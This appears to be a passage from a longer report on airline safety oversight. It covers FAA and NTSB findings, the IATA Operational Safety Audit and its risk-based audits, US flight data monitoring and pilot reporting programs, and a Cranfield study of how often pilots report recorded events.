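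Reviewers who rely on summaries can miss even more. Southwest bought 88 used aircraft, mostly from foreign airlines, and representatives acting for the FAA had to confirm that each one met US standards, which normally takes three to four weeks per aircraft. For 71 of them, the representatives gave approval on the same day as the repair station's inspection. Those whom DOT OIG auditors interviewed said they had used the airline's summary documents to meet its timetable. When Southwest later inspected 39 of the aircraft thoroughly, it found undocumented, nonconforming or unverifiable repairs on 24.

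In February 2026, the inspector general reported that FAA inspectors had trouble obtaining safety management data from United Airlines. AirlineGeeks' *Watchdog Faults FAA's Oversight of United's Maintenance Practices* attributes this partly to the airline's reluctance and partly to inspectors not knowing how to get access. These difficulties kept inspectors from fully evaluating maintenance issues and risk trends, according to Fortune (2026). United said it works closely with the FAA every day, and the FAA agreed to most of the inspector general's recommendations. The FAA had still not made all the improvements to its SMS reviews that the inspector general had recommended since 2019, according to Bloomberg Government's *FAA Resources 'Insufficient' to Oversee United Safety Risks* (2026).

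### Accidents that exposed weak internal checks

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates US aviation accidents, has also criticized airlines' internal checks. After a PenAir landing accident in Alaska killed a passenger, the NTSB faulted the airline's lack of internal safety systems as well as the FAA's oversight (Claims Journal, 2021).

On 29 April 2013, a National Airlines Boeing 747 freighter crashed just after takeoff from Bagram, Afghanistan, killing all seven crew. The plane was carrying five heavy armored vehicles under a US military contract. NTSB (2015) found that at least one vehicle had moved backward and damaged the hydraulic systems and tail controls, probably because the crew who loaded it had not restrained it properly. The airline's cargo manual omitted required information on how to restrain such loads. Thirteen months before the crash, a DOD survey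 had concluded that the airline met the military's quality and safety requirements.

The airline's director of safety told the NTSB that he had received no ASAP reports about cargo loading or shifting loads. Pilots and mechanics could use ASAP, but loadmasters, who check that cargo is secure, could not, mainly because they held no FAA certificate for the program to protect. They could file safety reports on the company's internal website, but the chief loadmaster said he had never received one from them about a load shift. An evaluator who counted reports by job would have found a silent group, much like the base at the invented airline.

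The program also had little independence. The chief loadmaster wrote the loading procedures and the training course, which he said he had "cut and paste from a lot of other manuals." He also trained the loadmasters and evaluated their work. The airline did not consult its three-person safety department about carrying heavy vehicles, and the department's director said nobody ever did a risk analysis.

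FAA inspectors had never watched National's staff secure heavy vehicles, and the check flights they observed in the US carried no cargo. When they learned that the airline was carrying these vehicles, they did no risk analysis because, in the lead operations inspector's words, "the manual seemed sufficient." An audit that compared the loading with the manual could have found nothing wrong, because the manual lacked the restraint information. By May 2015, a new FAA cargo team had reviewed the loading manuals of six airlines, including National, and found deficiencies in some of their procedures for restraining cargo.

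## The IATA Operational Safety Audit

The IATA Operational Safety Audit (IOSA) compares every airline with the same standards manual, so it can catch gaps in an airline's own manuals, like the one at National Airlines. If an airline has no procedure where the standards require one, the auditor records a finding.

In May 2026 the IOSA registry listed 449 airlines, according to IATA (2026). IATA's members have to be on it, and 94 non-members have joined too. Many airlines sell seats on each other's flights, an arrangement called codesharing, and use IOSA reports to vet their partners. The FAA also uses IOSA when it approves foreign codeshare partners of US airlines. An airline that wants codeshare partners therefore has a commercial reason to register.

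IATA says the manual contains 916 standards, but that figure probably includes recommended practices, since IATA's *Risk-Based IOSA Executive Brief* refers to more than 900 "Standards and Recommended Practices". IATA's *IOSA Standards Manual* (2023) explains that a standard always contains the word "shall". An airline that fails to meet a standard receives a finding, which it must fix. If it falls short of a recommended practice, the auditor records an observation, which the airline may ignore. Most of the manual's content comes from ICAO's annexes. Where a provision draws on both European and US rules, IATA adopts the less strict of the two, so registration sets a common minimum.

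### How an audit runs

The airline starts by auditing itself against the standards manual. At least three weeks before the auditors arrive, it sends them a list showing where its own manuals cover each standard. IATA's *IOSA Program Manual* (2024) requires at least 30 auditor days for a single airline, the equivalent of six people working five days. The team must do its on-site work at the airline's headquarters or operating bases, in a week when the airline is flying. If the airline is renewing its registration, the auditors first review its documents and records remotely.

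For each standard, the auditors check whether the airline has both documented and implemented it. Suppose the invented airline's manual says that pilots will get a reply to every safety report. That statement is enough to show that the requirement is documented. To check that it is implemented, an auditor would look at records of replies and interview both managers and their staff. The team must also watch certain activities in person, including a normal flight and a simulator session. For some designated standards, however, IATA accepts a detailed plan to implement the requirement later.

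Every finding must cite a specific standard and the evidence against the airline. Within 45 days of the closing meeting, the airline and IATA agree on a corrective plan that includes a root cause analysis. IATA closes a finding only after verifying that the airline has put a complete and permanent fix in place. As written, this process is stricter than the FAA's handling of American Airlines.

A new applicant has 12 months from the closing meeting to close all its findings. A registered airline normally has to close them before its current registration expires, or IATA removes it from the registry. IATA can extend the deadline by up to 120 days for circumstances it accepts as extenuating, or accept a temporary fix for up to 180 days. Registration lasts 24 months. For new airlines, that period starts at the closing meeting, so one that takes ten months to close its findings spends only about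 14 months on the registry before it has to renew.

Because airlines normally have to close every finding, the registry doesn't show whether an airline had two findings or 60. IATA discourages airlines from advertising an audit with no findings as a mark of success. This seems sensible, since an airline that wants a clean result has a reason to hide problems from the auditors.

Between audits, airlines must tell IATA within 30 days about accidents, serious incidents, regulatory sanctions and serious financial trouble. IATA can then order an extra audit at the airline's expense. It also considers information from other sources, so it may learn of an accident that the airline didn't report.

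### Who employs the auditors, who pays and who reads the report

Until the end of 2024, outside companies accredited by IATA carried out the conventional audits. IATA has since phased out these companies and engages the auditors itself. Lillywhite's 2022 IATA slides, *The future of safety-auditing*, describe a plan to recruit and train freelance auditors. IATA asks applicants for flight operations auditing to have five years' experience as a pilot of large aircraft and at least ten previous aviation audits.

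An auditor may not take part if he has advised the airline in the past two years on matters covered by IOSA, has a financial interest in the airline, or has a close relative affiliated with it. The airline may reject one proposed auditor without giving a reason.

The airline pays IATA the full cost of the audit, and under the risk-based program it also covers the auditors' travel and accommodation. It therefore pays its own trade association to audit it, and the association requires its members to pass. But only IATA conducts IOSA audits, so an airline cannot choose a more lenient auditor, and a separate quality assurance program examines a selection of the reports. Regulators also rely on the results and might stop if they found the audits lenient. Still, IATA has more of a stake in the outcome than a national regulator should have.

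The airline owns the audit report once IATA issues it. Another airline needs the owner's permission to read it and must sign a non-disclosure agreement. Regulators also need permission if they request the report from IATA, though national law may oblige the airline to hand it over. IATA will not release a report to anyone whose local laws could lead to its publication. Outsiders can see whether an airline is on the registry and any notes on its status, such as a suspension.

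Within these limits, airlines share reports often. Lillywhite counts 4,650 exchanges in 2021, when the registry listed 400 airlines. IATA estimates that sharing has saved the industry more than 6,400 redundant audits. Confidentiality presumably makes airlines more open with the auditors, but it prevents outside researchers from checking how strict the auditors are.

### Reporting systems, flight data and internal audits

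Each standard has a list of "auditor actions", which are fixed steps for gathering enough evidence to decide whether the airline conforms. Three groups of standards apply most directly to how an airline handles incidents.

One group of audit standards covers the safety reporting system and the program for identifying hazards. At a hypothetical airline, an auditor would ask for the written reporting procedure, a sample of reports and evidence of what managers did about them. The auditor would also ask pilots how they file a report and what happened to the last one they filed.

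*Risk Pictures in Asia Pacific from Risk-based IOSA* (Ngai, 2026), a slide deck for ICAO's Asia-Pacific safety team, counts 10 findings against this reporting standard in 2023, 28 in 2024 and 42 in 2025. IATA was rapidly expanding its new risk-based audits over those years. If all 42 findings came from the 229 risk-based audits of 2025, fewer than one in five of the airlines audited fell short. A separate provision on sending safety reports to IATA's shared incident database produced 168 findings in 2025, so airlines seem much better at collecting reports than at sharing them.

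Flight data analysis, IATA's term for flight data monitoring, has its own standards. The current edition of the manual updates the aircraft weights at which they apply, to match new ICAO thresholds. An auditor would want to know which aircraft the program covers, what limits the software uses and what the airline did about the events it found. IATA's *IOSA Audit Handbook Tables and Mandatory Observations* links some of these standards, so if an airline fails one, the auditor may have to fail it on the main flight data standard too.

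An older version of the flight data standard, dated April 2007 and quoted in the pilots' forum thread *Can an air carrier pass an IOSA audit without an ASAP-type of program?*, required airlines to have a non-punitive program that protected the sources of its data. Airlines could either systematically download recorded flight data or combine several sources, such as readouts from flight recorders, confidential crew reports, crew interviews and findings from internal audits.

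The second option let an airline without routine downloads learn something about its flights. But an airline that relied mainly on reports and interviews could not have calculated a reporting rate, because a pilot who kept an event out of his report would probably not mention it in an interview either.

The standards on quality assurance cover the airline's own audits. During its two-year registration, an airline must use internal audits to monitor whether it still conforms to the IOSA standards. An IOSA auditor would look at the audit schedule, the internal auditors' training, and evidence that earlier corrections worked.

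IATA's reference manual for its audit programs (effective January 2027) includes a useful test of independence: an auditor's impartiality is compromised if the manager of the audited area has any part in appraising the auditor's performance, even if the appraisal does not affect pay. If the director of safety in the FAA's sample manual appraises the head of internal evaluation, the head's review of the director's reporting system would fail this test.

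### The move to risk-based audits

In a conventional IOSA audit, the team checked every airline against every standard and marked each standard as conforming or not. With 916 standards and the minimum 30 auditor days, auditors working eight hours a day would have about 15 minutes per standard. In that time an auditor can find the relevant page of the airline's manual, but often can't check whether staff follow it.

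IATA began changing to risk-based audits in 2022. It now starts by ranking all the standards as high, medium or low priority for the industry as a whole. If more aircraft are running off runways worldwide, for example, IATA raises the priority of the standards meant to prevent this. It then adjusts the ranking for each airline's type of operation, recent safety events and audit history. Auditors examine high-priority standards in depth and may check less critical ones less often if the airline has met them several times in a row. New applicants still go through a full audit.

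Only the auditors can see how the standards are ranked, so the airline cannot prepare just for those the team will examine closely. The drawback of ranking is that a low-priority problem may go unnoticed for longer.

In 2025, IATA carried out 229 risk-based audits. Auditors found, on average, twice as many nonconformities as in conventional audits, although they tested fewer standards. IATA suggests in its *Risk-based IOSA FAQs* (2023), written after the trial audits, that the increase may reflect better audit methods rather than a decline in safety at the airlines.

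The numbers mostly support this. The total number of problems found doubled. Choosing riskier standards would raise the number found per standard but not the total, because conventional audits covered those same standards and all the others. Unless the airlines got worse or the standards got much harder, conventional auditors were missing at least half of what auditors find now. The FAA's reviews of American Airlines' SMS showed a similar pattern.

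This raises doubts about the older registrations. For about two decades, airlines and regulators relied on audits that apparently missed many departures from IATA's own standards. The effect on safety depends on which standards were involved, and an average count of nonconformities doesn't identify them.

### Maturity grades

Renewal audits now include a maturity assessment, which grades how well a program works beyond the minimum. The assessment covers the SMS, flight data analysis, flight crew training and fatigue management, according to IATA (2025). Lillywhite lists five levels: Low, Basic, Established, Mature and Leading. These resemble the scale from "present" to "effective" that several regulators use.

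An airline can renew its registration with a low maturity grade, because IATA requires only that it conform to the standards. The airline receives its grades in a separate report, and IATA does not intend them for comparing airlines. IATA has raised the possibility of auditing airlines with high grades less often. That would reward good programs, but it would also give airlines a reason to argue with auditors about their grades, and more time would pass before anyone checked whether a grade was still deserved.

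Ngai reports an average score of 3.20, labeled "Mature", after more than 330 risk-based audits covering 74% of registered airlines. The Asia-Pacific average was also 3.20. Lillywhite's slides label an example score of 2.7 "Established", so if IATA has kept the same scale, "Mature" begins somewhere between 2.7 and 3.20, and the average airline may be only just above that boundary. An average also hides the weakest airlines, which a regulator or codeshare partner would most want to know about. Only 5% of airlines had been through a second risk-based audit, so it is too early to tell whether scores improve over time.

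The breakdown for Asia-Pacific is more informative than the average:

| Doing well | Needing improvement |
|---|---|
| Safety training and communication | Choosing and monitoring contractors |
| Training of flight crew and their instructors | Quality assurance, including auditors' qualifications and training in root cause analysis |
| Risk management, including hazard identification, safety reporting and investigation | Safety assurance, including managing change and using indicators that warn of problems early |

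Airlines in the region are apparently better at gathering reports of problems than at checking whether their controls work. Ngai also says they should rate the risk of their internal audit findings and connect quality assurance more closely with the SMS. Internal auditors with little training in root causes are likely to repeat American Airlines' mistake of blaming individuals for problems in the system.

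Even high grades for both safety reporting and flight data analysis would leave an airline's reporting rate unknown if nobody compared the two.

Governments may soon see more of these results. *Enhancing Safety Management System Effectiveness in the Airline Industry Through Risk-Based IOSA* (2026), an IATA paper for the same regional meeting, proposes sharing combined results with states after removing the airlines' names. This would help a regulator decide which topics to examine, but not which airlines.

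### Are registered airlines safer?

According to IATA, IOSA-registered airlines had 0.98 accidents per million flights in 2025, compared with 2.55 for other airlines. Since 2005, other airlines' accident rate has been almost three times that of registered airlines. IATA concludes that IOSA "is demonstrated to improve safety performance."

The figures show a real difference between the two groups, but they do not show that IOSA caused it. Registered airlines differ from the rest in size, fleet, home regulator and the airports they use. IATA's fact sheet does not adjust for these differences or cite an independent study that does. Such a study, if one exists, would be much better evidence than the raw rates.

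Region alone could account for much of the gap between registered airlines and the others. Africa had 7.86 accidents per million flights in 2025, while the rate in Asia-Pacific fell from 1.08 the year before, according to Asian Aviation's *IATA: Safety improves from 2024*. Suppose that all airlines in one region have 0.9 accidents per million flights and all airlines in another have 7.9. If registered airlines made 1% of their flights in the riskier region and the others made 24%, their overall rates would be 0.97 and 2.58, almost exactly the gap that IATA reports, even though registration makes no difference in this example.

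The real split is probably less lopsided, so region may explain only part of the gap. Differences in fleets could explain more of it. For instance, turboprops were involved in 71% of African airlines' accidents, but that doesn't show they are riskier unless their share of flights is also known.

There is also a selection effect. An airline that expects to fail has little reason to pay for an audit, and IATA suspends airlines whose national license is temporarily withdrawn, so the registry would contain safer airlines on average even if the audits changed nothing. Registration would still be useful to an airline choosing between two codeshare partners, but it would not help an airline decide whether an audit would make its own flights safer.

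IOSA probably helps somewhat. Auditors find problems, and IATA verifies the corrections before it closes the findings. It would be surprising if none of those corrections ever prevented an accident. But the effect could account for anywhere from a tiny share to most of the reported gap, and the published rates are not enough to narrow that range.

Accidents are also too rare to judge an individual airline by. At 2.55 accidents per million flights, an unregistered airline with 20,000 flights a year would average about one accident every 20 years, so a long clean record is weak evidence of safety. A clean audit is weak evidence too, as the crash of a business-jet operator after an outside audit illustrates.

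A better test would follow the same airlines before and after they register, and compare them with similar airlines that register later. IATA could also test its maturity grades by checking whether airlines with higher grades have fewer unstable approaches per thousand landings in the following year. It runs a flight data sharing program that includes 133 registered airlines, and its rules allow statistical analysis of audit results as long as nobody can identify the airline. Counting incident reports would be a poor substitute, because an airline with a better reporting system may well file more of them.

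## How US airlines link pilot reports to flight recordings

US airlines collect flight recordings through flight operational quality assurance (FOQA) and pilots' reports through a separate program, the Aviation Safety Action Program (ASAP). Both programs are voluntary, and both limit who may learn a pilot's name and what they may do with it. These limits make it harder to match reports with recordings, because someone at the airline must know which report belongs to which flight.

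### From the recorder to the trend report

The FAA's *Flight Operational Quality Assurance* (2004) explains how to run a flight data monitoring program, and the FAA still lists this guidance as active. Besides the crash-protected recorder that accident investigators use, an aircraft in the program usually carries a quick access recorder, which stores flight data on a removable card or sends it over a wireless link. In 2004, some of these recorders could record more than 2,000 measurements. Mechanics collect the cards during scheduled maintenance, every 3 to 20 days in the FAA's account, and send them to the airline's FOQA office.

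An airline's software checks every flight against a list of limits. One event on the FAA's sample list is "Approach Speed High". Below 1,000 feet, the software compares the aircraft's airspeed with its reference speed, the landing speed calculated for its weight. It records an event if the airspeed is higher by more than a set margin, which the FAA lets the airline choose. For example, if the margin is 20 knots and the reference speed is 140 knots, the software records an event when a captain is still flying at 165 knots at 800 feet.

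An airline can also set several thresholds for one kind of event. In the FAA's example, the airline counts every bank of 45 degrees or more but considers contacting the crew only when the bank reaches 60 degrees.

An analyst then removes false events. Suppose another crew has the same reference speed of 140 knots and flies at 156, within the limit. If the recorded weight is too low, the software may calculate a reference speed of 134 knots and flag the crew for flying 22 knots above it. The UK Civil Aviation Authority's *Flight Data Monitoring* (2013) lists aircraft weight among the subtler sources of error. Accurate data can also produce a false event, such as when an aircraft deliberately leaves one runway's approach path to move across to a parallel runway.

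In the FAA's sample plan for an airline, the analyst has seven business days from the data's arrival to finish this check. After that, the airline permanently removes anything that could identify the flight or its crew, so nobody can ask the pilots what happened. Even within the deadline, a pilot could get a call about an approach he flew nearly a month earlier if the card stayed in the aircraft for 20 days.

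The remaining events go into trend reports, which a monitoring team of airline staff and pilots' representatives reviews every month. The FAA considers combined data more useful than data from any single flight for finding the root causes of systemic problems. For example, if every type of aircraft descends too steeply at one airport, the cause is probably the airport's procedures. If only one type does, the team should look at that type.

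The team also has to group the data sensibly. After a Boeing 767 landed hard at Bristol, England, investigators found that the airline had an unusually high rate of hard landings on one of the airport's runways. The airline had missed this because it counted hard landings by airport, and the total for Bristol looked normal. It had also never set a rate above which it would act. The UK Civil Aviation Authority now recommends that airlines analyze landings by runway and set such a rate.

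Many programs also keep a few measurements from every flight, because limits flag only the flights that cross them. If the typical speed at 800 feet rises from 5 to 12 knots above the reference speed, the airline can see the change before many flights exceed the limit of 20.

### How a pilot's report becomes a case

ASAP covers pilots, mechanics, flight attendants, dispatchers and ramp workers if their employer has signed an agreement with the FAA that includes their group. If the group has a union, the union normally signs too. The FAA's *Aviation Safety Action Program* (2020) sets out the current rules. An airline may use the program to meet Part 5's requirement for a confidential reporting system.

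In 2017 the FAA was still pushing for reports to be filed within 24 hours, though a senior official said new guidance would be more flexible, according to AIN (2017), an aviation news outlet. The 2020 guidance sets no fixed number of hours. A review committee decides whether accepting a late report is in the best interest of safety.

The committee has one representative each from the airline's management, the employees or their union, and the FAA. It investigates the event, sometimes by interviewing the reporter, and decides whether to accept the report and what to do about the problem. Decisions need consensus, which means every member can accept the result, even if some would prefer a different one. If the members can't agree on a report about an apparent violation, the FAA's member decides whether to accept it.

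Since 2018, US law has presumed that a report is acceptable, but the committee excludes some after review. The FAA calls five serious grounds for exclusion the "Big Five": criminal activity, substance abuse, controlled substances, alcohol and intentional falsification. The FAA may use the full text of a report excluded on any of these grounds as evidence, and the airline may use it to discipline the employee.

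The committee also excludes reports of reckless or intentional violations and of events outside the employee's job, and it may exclude repeated violations with the same cause. In these cases, the FAA's member passes on only basic facts, such as the flight number, the time and the apparent violation. FAA investigators may start their own inquiry from these facts but may not use the report itself.

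"Intentional" is hard to apply to a fast approach. The main text of the FAA guidance defines it as knowingly breaking a regulation or doing something "otherwise prohibited", while the appendix mentions only laws and regulations. If a captain knows he is too fast at 1,000 feet and lands anyway, against his airline's procedures, his report could be excluded under the first definition and accepted under the second. That uncertainty gives pilots a reason not to report the decisions their airline most needs to understand.

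When the committee accepts a report, the FAA takes no action against the reporter. The committee may require counseling or extra training, which stays out of the employee's official training records. If an employee who appears to have broken a rule does not complete the counseling or training, the committee excludes the report. The committee can also recommend changes to the airline's procedures. The airline may refuse, but the program's manager must record why, so an auditor could list every rejected recommendation and ask what happened next.

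### When the report is the only evidence

The FAA calls a report "sole-source" when all the available evidence of the event comes from ASAP reports. If the captain's fast approach set off no alarm and no controller complained, the FAA would know of it only because he reported it. The committee can't exclude a sole-source report for being late, which makes sense because without the report the FAA wouldn't learn of the event at all.

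If a controller had also reported the flight, the FAA could investigate using the controller's evidence. An accepted ASAP report would still protect the captain from FAA action, but the airline could discipline him based on what it learned from the controller.

The FAA's examples of independent evidence include controllers' reports, hotline complaints and accident reports, but not FOQA data. Since the FAA normally sees that data only in summary form, a report can probably still count as sole-source even if the event was recorded. The guidance doesn't settle this, so an airline would do well to put its own rule in writing for its pilots.

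The program also gives each pilot some reason to file a report in case the other does, though this has no effect if both stay silent. If the first officer reports the fast approach and the captain does not, the committee can invite the captain to file too. If he doesn't file in time, the FAA's member refers his possible violation for investigation.

### The gatekeeper

Only the gatekeeper, typically an airline captain chosen by the pilots' union, can connect a recorded event to a pilot. The software hides identifying details from everyone else. If the monitoring team wants to know why an event happened, the gatekeeper must agree before anyone contacts the crew, and normally the gatekeeper contacts them.

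Pilots are more likely to speak openly to a colleague than to the manager who assigns their flights, and a fellow captain can tell whether an explanation is plausible. But the arrangement lets a union representative block an inquiry, and the managers who asked for it can do little to check whether he was right to refuse.

The gatekeeper can also link the two programs, because he can look up the flight behind a recorded event and see whether anyone filed a report about it. The FAA does not require this; it only advises airlines to consider integrating FOQA data with programs such as ASAP. It also does not instruct gatekeepers to ask for missing reports, although an airline and its union could agree that they should.

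### One fast approach, three routes

Say the captain who flew at 165 knots files an ASAP report that evening. He explains that controllers kept the aircraft high until late and that he expected to slow down in time. A week later the software records the event, and the gatekeeper matches it to his report. The airline now knows that the aircraft was 25 knots above its reference speed and why the captain thought he could continue. The UK Civil Aviation Authority advises airlines to match records partly so that they don't investigate the same event twice, each time with half the evidence.

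If the captain files nothing, the airline has only the recording. The monitoring team has to decide within the seven business days whether 25 knots is serious enough for a call. If it is, the gatekeeper phones the captain and can suggest that he file a report, which the review committee might accept even though it is late. Otherwise, the approach is just added to the monthly event count. The airline will know that somebody flew too fast at that airport, but it won't learn about the late descent unless another crew mentions it.

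The captain may also report an approach for which the software shows no event. The aircraft may have had no suitable recorder, since an airline typically starts its program with 15 to 25 aircraft. Its speed may have stayed just within the limit. Or the captain may have reported something that no limit covers, such as a first officer who noticed the speed and said nothing.

The software can also be wrong. The UK Civil Aviation Authority advises airlines to follow up when a pilot clearly describes an event that the software should have caught, because the data or the detection rule may be faulty. An airline can therefore use pilots' reports to check its monitoring system, as well as using recordings to find missing reports.

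### What protects the pilots

Pilots' unions would have little reason to accept routine monitoring if managers or the FAA could use the data to punish their members. Federal rules and the airline's agreement with the union protect pilots from such punishment.

The FAA's rule *Flight Operational Quality Assurance Program* (2001) limits enforcement based on flight data. An airline gets this protection only if the FAA has approved its program, and the FAA can withdraw approval if the airline ignores a dangerous trend or a continuing violation. The U.S. Code restricts disclosure of data from both the pilot-reporting and flight-data programs, and the FAA's *Designation of Flight Operational Quality Assurance Information as Protected from Public Disclosure* (2022) similarly protects the flight data the agency receives.

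| Possible use against a pilot | Flight data | ASAP report |
|---|---|---|
| FAA enforcement | Not allowed if the FAA approved the program, except for criminal or deliberate acts | None if the committee accepts the report |
| Discipline by the airline | The FAA's sample plan rules it out completely | Not allowed, except for the "Big Five", but the airline may act on independent evidence |
| Public disclosure | Restricted | Restricted, unless the committee rejects the report |

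The FAA's exception for deliberate acts applies to both flight data and reports. If investigators accuse a captain of deliberately breaking a regulation, the captain could lose both protections.

It is hard to say how much these protections increase reporting. The UK Civil Aviation Authority writes that decades of British experience show pilots are unlikely to be disciplined because of monitoring, and that the data more often supports them. The regulator has worked with these programs since the 1970s, so its account is reassuring, but it gives no figures and describes how airlines treat pilots rather than how many events pilots report.

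### What the protections hide from an auditor

FAA inspectors may see an airline's combined flight data, including trends for each type of aircraft, but not individual flights with the crews' names. They normally review the data at a quarterly meeting on the airline's premises and do not take copies. An internal evaluator can also use FOQA information, but the gatekeeper still controls access to crews' identities.

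Suppose an auditor learns that fast approaches at one airport rose from 8 to 14 per 1,000 landings over a year. She can't tell from the trend whether controllers changed the arrival route, the airline's new pilots misjudge the descent, or crews are hurrying to make up for delays, and each cause would require a different correction.

Airlines can sometimes find a likely reason for a crew's mistake without asking them. In one British example, an analyst noticed that a crew who broke off a landing had waited more than 30 seconds after moving the flaps before raising the wheels. The airline added the maneuver to its next simulator checks, which showed how easily pilots forgot the wheels when the one not flying failed to call out that the aircraft was climbing. This worked because other crews could repeat the mistake in a simulator, so it would work less well for a mistake caused by fatigue or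 a cockpit argument.

After the airline removes flight numbers and dates, nobody can match events to reports one by one, which also makes it harder to calculate a reporting rate. An auditor can still compare totals. If the software recorded 60 fast approaches at an airport last year and the ASAP database holds nine reports of fast approaches there, pilots reported at most 15% of the recorded events. The true rate could be lower, because two pilots may have reported the same approach and some reports may describe approaches that stayed within the limit. This calculation assumes that the auditor has found all the relevant reports, including any that staff filed under another heading, such as air traffic control.

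A more exact method would have the gatekeeper mark each event "reported" or "not reported" before the airline removes the flight's identity. The auditor would then get the true reporting rate without seeing any names. She would have to trust the gatekeeper's marks, though a second gatekeeper could check a sample while the identities were still available.

An auditor can check whether the system for contacting crews works. In the FAA's sample plan, the program manager keeps a log of each safety issue, the people notified and the outcome, with crews' identities removed. If the log shows 40 serious events but only two calls to crews, the auditor can ask whether the team rarely wanted an explanation or the gatekeeper rarely agreed to contact the crew.

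### Where monitoring is mandatory

ICAO's monitoring standard for large airplanes took effect in January 2005, and UK and European law now require monitoring. The FAA has kept its program voluntary, and in January 2026 it sought to continue the program's information collection, according to PolicyRisk's *Pilots' Data Dashboards Get FAA Green Light* (2026).

British guidance also links recordings to reports more firmly. The UK Civil Aviation Authority's *AMC1 ORO.AOC.130 Flight data monitoring*, which has the same number and title as EASA's guidance, makes every crew member responsible for reporting events. Like the North Macedonia CAA's checklist, it calls for a late report when monitoring reveals a serious incident that nobody reported.

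Because ASAP is voluntary, an auditor can normally record a low reporting rate at a US airline as a concern at most, not a finding, as with the silent base at the invented airline. In the UK, an auditor can treat a crew's failure to report a serious incident as a departure from a stated expectation.

The 2013 British guidance goes further and describes monitoring as "a useful audit tool, confirming reporting standards in an established programme". It lists events for which an airline might check that a report exists, including hard landings, stall warnings, engine failures and takeoffs abandoned at high speed. It also suggests linking the databases so that software can point out related records. A hard landing, for example, should produce a crew report, a recorded event and a maintenance report, so an airline that finds only two knows something went wrong with the third.

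The UK Civil Aviation Authority does not want airlines to use flight data to test a reporter's memory. Pilots may resent a check on whether they remembered the speed correctly much more than a check on whether a report exists. North Macedonia's inspectors, by contrast, look for both checks.

British airlines and pilots' representatives must agree in writing on who may see the data and how to contact crews. Unlike the FAA's sample plan, this agreement must specify when the airline may withdraw confidentiality because of gross negligence or a significant continuing danger. According to the 2013 guidance, airlines almost never do this, because pilots usually file a report once a trusted colleague asks them to.

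Courts can also order a British airline to hand over flight data, and even to identify the crew if that matters to the case. Leaving the data unread carries legal risk too. The UK Civil Aviation Authority warns that someone could argue an airline is liable for not doing an analysis that would have revealed a problem before an accident.

EASA's *Regular update of the air operations rules* (2024) proposed changes to strengthen monitoring programs in Europe. But a legal duty to monitor flights doesn't by itself produce a complete comparison with pilot reports. The British practice of asking for late reports covers serious incidents. Most of the events that monitoring finds are less hazardous, and airlines normally don't identify the crews involved. A British auditor might therefore know no more than an American one about how often pilots report events such as the captain's fast approach.

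## One European airline's recorded events compared with its pilots' reports

One major European airline gave researchers at Cranfield University in the UK data on 123,140 flights made between June 2019 and May 2021 (Nichanian, Li and Braithwaite, 2023, *Analysis of event severity of Flight Data Monitoring versus pilots’ reporting rate*). The airline's software had found 3,702 events on those flights, and pilots had also filed safety reports for 398 of them, a reporting rate of 10.75%.

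The invented airline whose pilots reported 20 of 200 unstable approaches is therefore fairly realistic. But the real airline's overall reporting rate is an average of very different rates for different kinds of event.

### Reporting rates by type of event

The airline sorted its events by the kind of accident they could lead to, using EASA's categories.

| Possible accident | Recorded events | Events with a pilot's report | Reporting rate |
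|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-air collision | 173 | 93 | 53.8% |
| Flying into terrain | 307 | 55 | 17.9% |
| Loss of control in flight | 895 | 149 | 16.6% |
| Runway excursion | 2,327 | 101 | 4.3% |

In a runway excursion, an aircraft runs off the end or side of the runway. The recorded events that could lead to one typically involve unstable approaches or landings too far along the runway. The case of the captain who flew at 165 knots would probably belong in this group. Pilots reported only about one in 23 of the group's events.

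In the flight data, events involving runway excursion risks are 13 times as common as those involving collision risks. But pilots filed 101 reports about runway excursion risks and 93 about collision risks, so an airline that ranked its problems by counting these reports would wrongly conclude that the two were about equally common.

### Events that pilots must report

The collision group has a high reporting rate partly because it includes events that pilots must report. ICAO's rules require a report when a collision avoidance system commands a climb or descent because another aircraft is too close. Pilots can choose whether to report the group's other events, which are departures from the assigned altitude.

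Before the pandemic, the collision alarms made up 49% of the group's 128 events, or about 63. Pilots filed 71 reports for the whole group. If they reported every alarm, as they should have, only about eight reports were for the 65 altitude deviations, a rate of 12%. Voluntary reporting may therefore have been no better for this group than for terrain or loss of control. The rate for altitude deviations would be higher if pilots failed to report some alarms.

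Go-arounds, which the airline requires pilots to report, are a second example. Li, Nichanian and colleagues (2022) included them when analyzing the same flights in *Investigating the impacts of COVID-19 on aviation safety*, and counted 4,761 events and 1,384 reports. Subtracting the later paper's figures, which exclude go-arounds, leaves 1,059 go-arounds, of which pilots reported 986, or 93%. This result is approximate because it assumes that the two papers otherwise counted the same events, and their rates for collision events differ slightly.

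Including go-arounds raises the airline's overall reporting rate from 10.75% to 29%, although no pilot has filed an extra report. An auditor should therefore ask for separate rates for compulsory and voluntary reports, and for each type of event.

The 93% does not show that a rule would produce the same rate for fast approaches, because pilots can only report what they notice. A crew always knows when it has gone around, and so do air traffic controllers, but a crew can land too fast without realizing that it crossed one of the software's limits.

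Still, the rule gives an auditor a standard to apply. She could record a finding for each of the roughly 73 go-arounds that apparently had no report, but not for the 2,226 unreported runway events.

### Severity

The airline's software also gives each event a severity score. The scale starts at zero and has no fixed maximum, and the highest score in the data was 298. Some events either happen or don't, and these get a fixed score. For example, a terrain warning that requires the crew to climb immediately at maximum effort scores 100. Other events, such as flying too fast, get a higher score the larger the deviation.

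| Severity score | Recorded events | Events with a pilot's report | Reporting rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–24 | 982 | 134 | 13.6% |
| 25–49 | 1,581 | 89 | 5.6% |
| 50–74 | 596 | 67 | 11.2% |
| 75–298 | 543 | 108 | 19.9% |

Pilots reported the most severe events most often, but they still did not report four in five of them. If the airline had relied on reports alone, it would have missed 435 events with a score of 75 or more.

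Oddly, pilots reported the mildest events more often than those in the two middle bands. Nichanian and colleagues attribute this to collision events, which tend to have low scores and high reporting rates. They do not break down the severity bands by event type, but an extreme case shows that this explanation is possible. If all 173 collision events were in the lowest band, removing them would leave 809 events and 41 reports in that band, a rate of 5.1%, and the reporting rate would then increase with severity at every step.

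Runway events had the highest average severity and the lowest reporting rate. The software uses a different severity formula for each type of event, so a long landing that scores 80 is not necessarily as dangerous as an altitude deviation that scores 80. These figures therefore don't establish that pilots ignore the most dangerous events. Comparisons between events of the same type are safer, so an auditor would do better to check how many of the worst long landings pilots reported than to compare the average severity of runway and collision events.

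### Rechecking the comparison between fleets

According to the paper's table, pilots reported 291 of 3,028 short-haul events (9.6%) and 107 of 674 long-haul events (15.9%). These counts contradict the paper's conclusion that short-haul and long-haul pilots were about equally willing to report.

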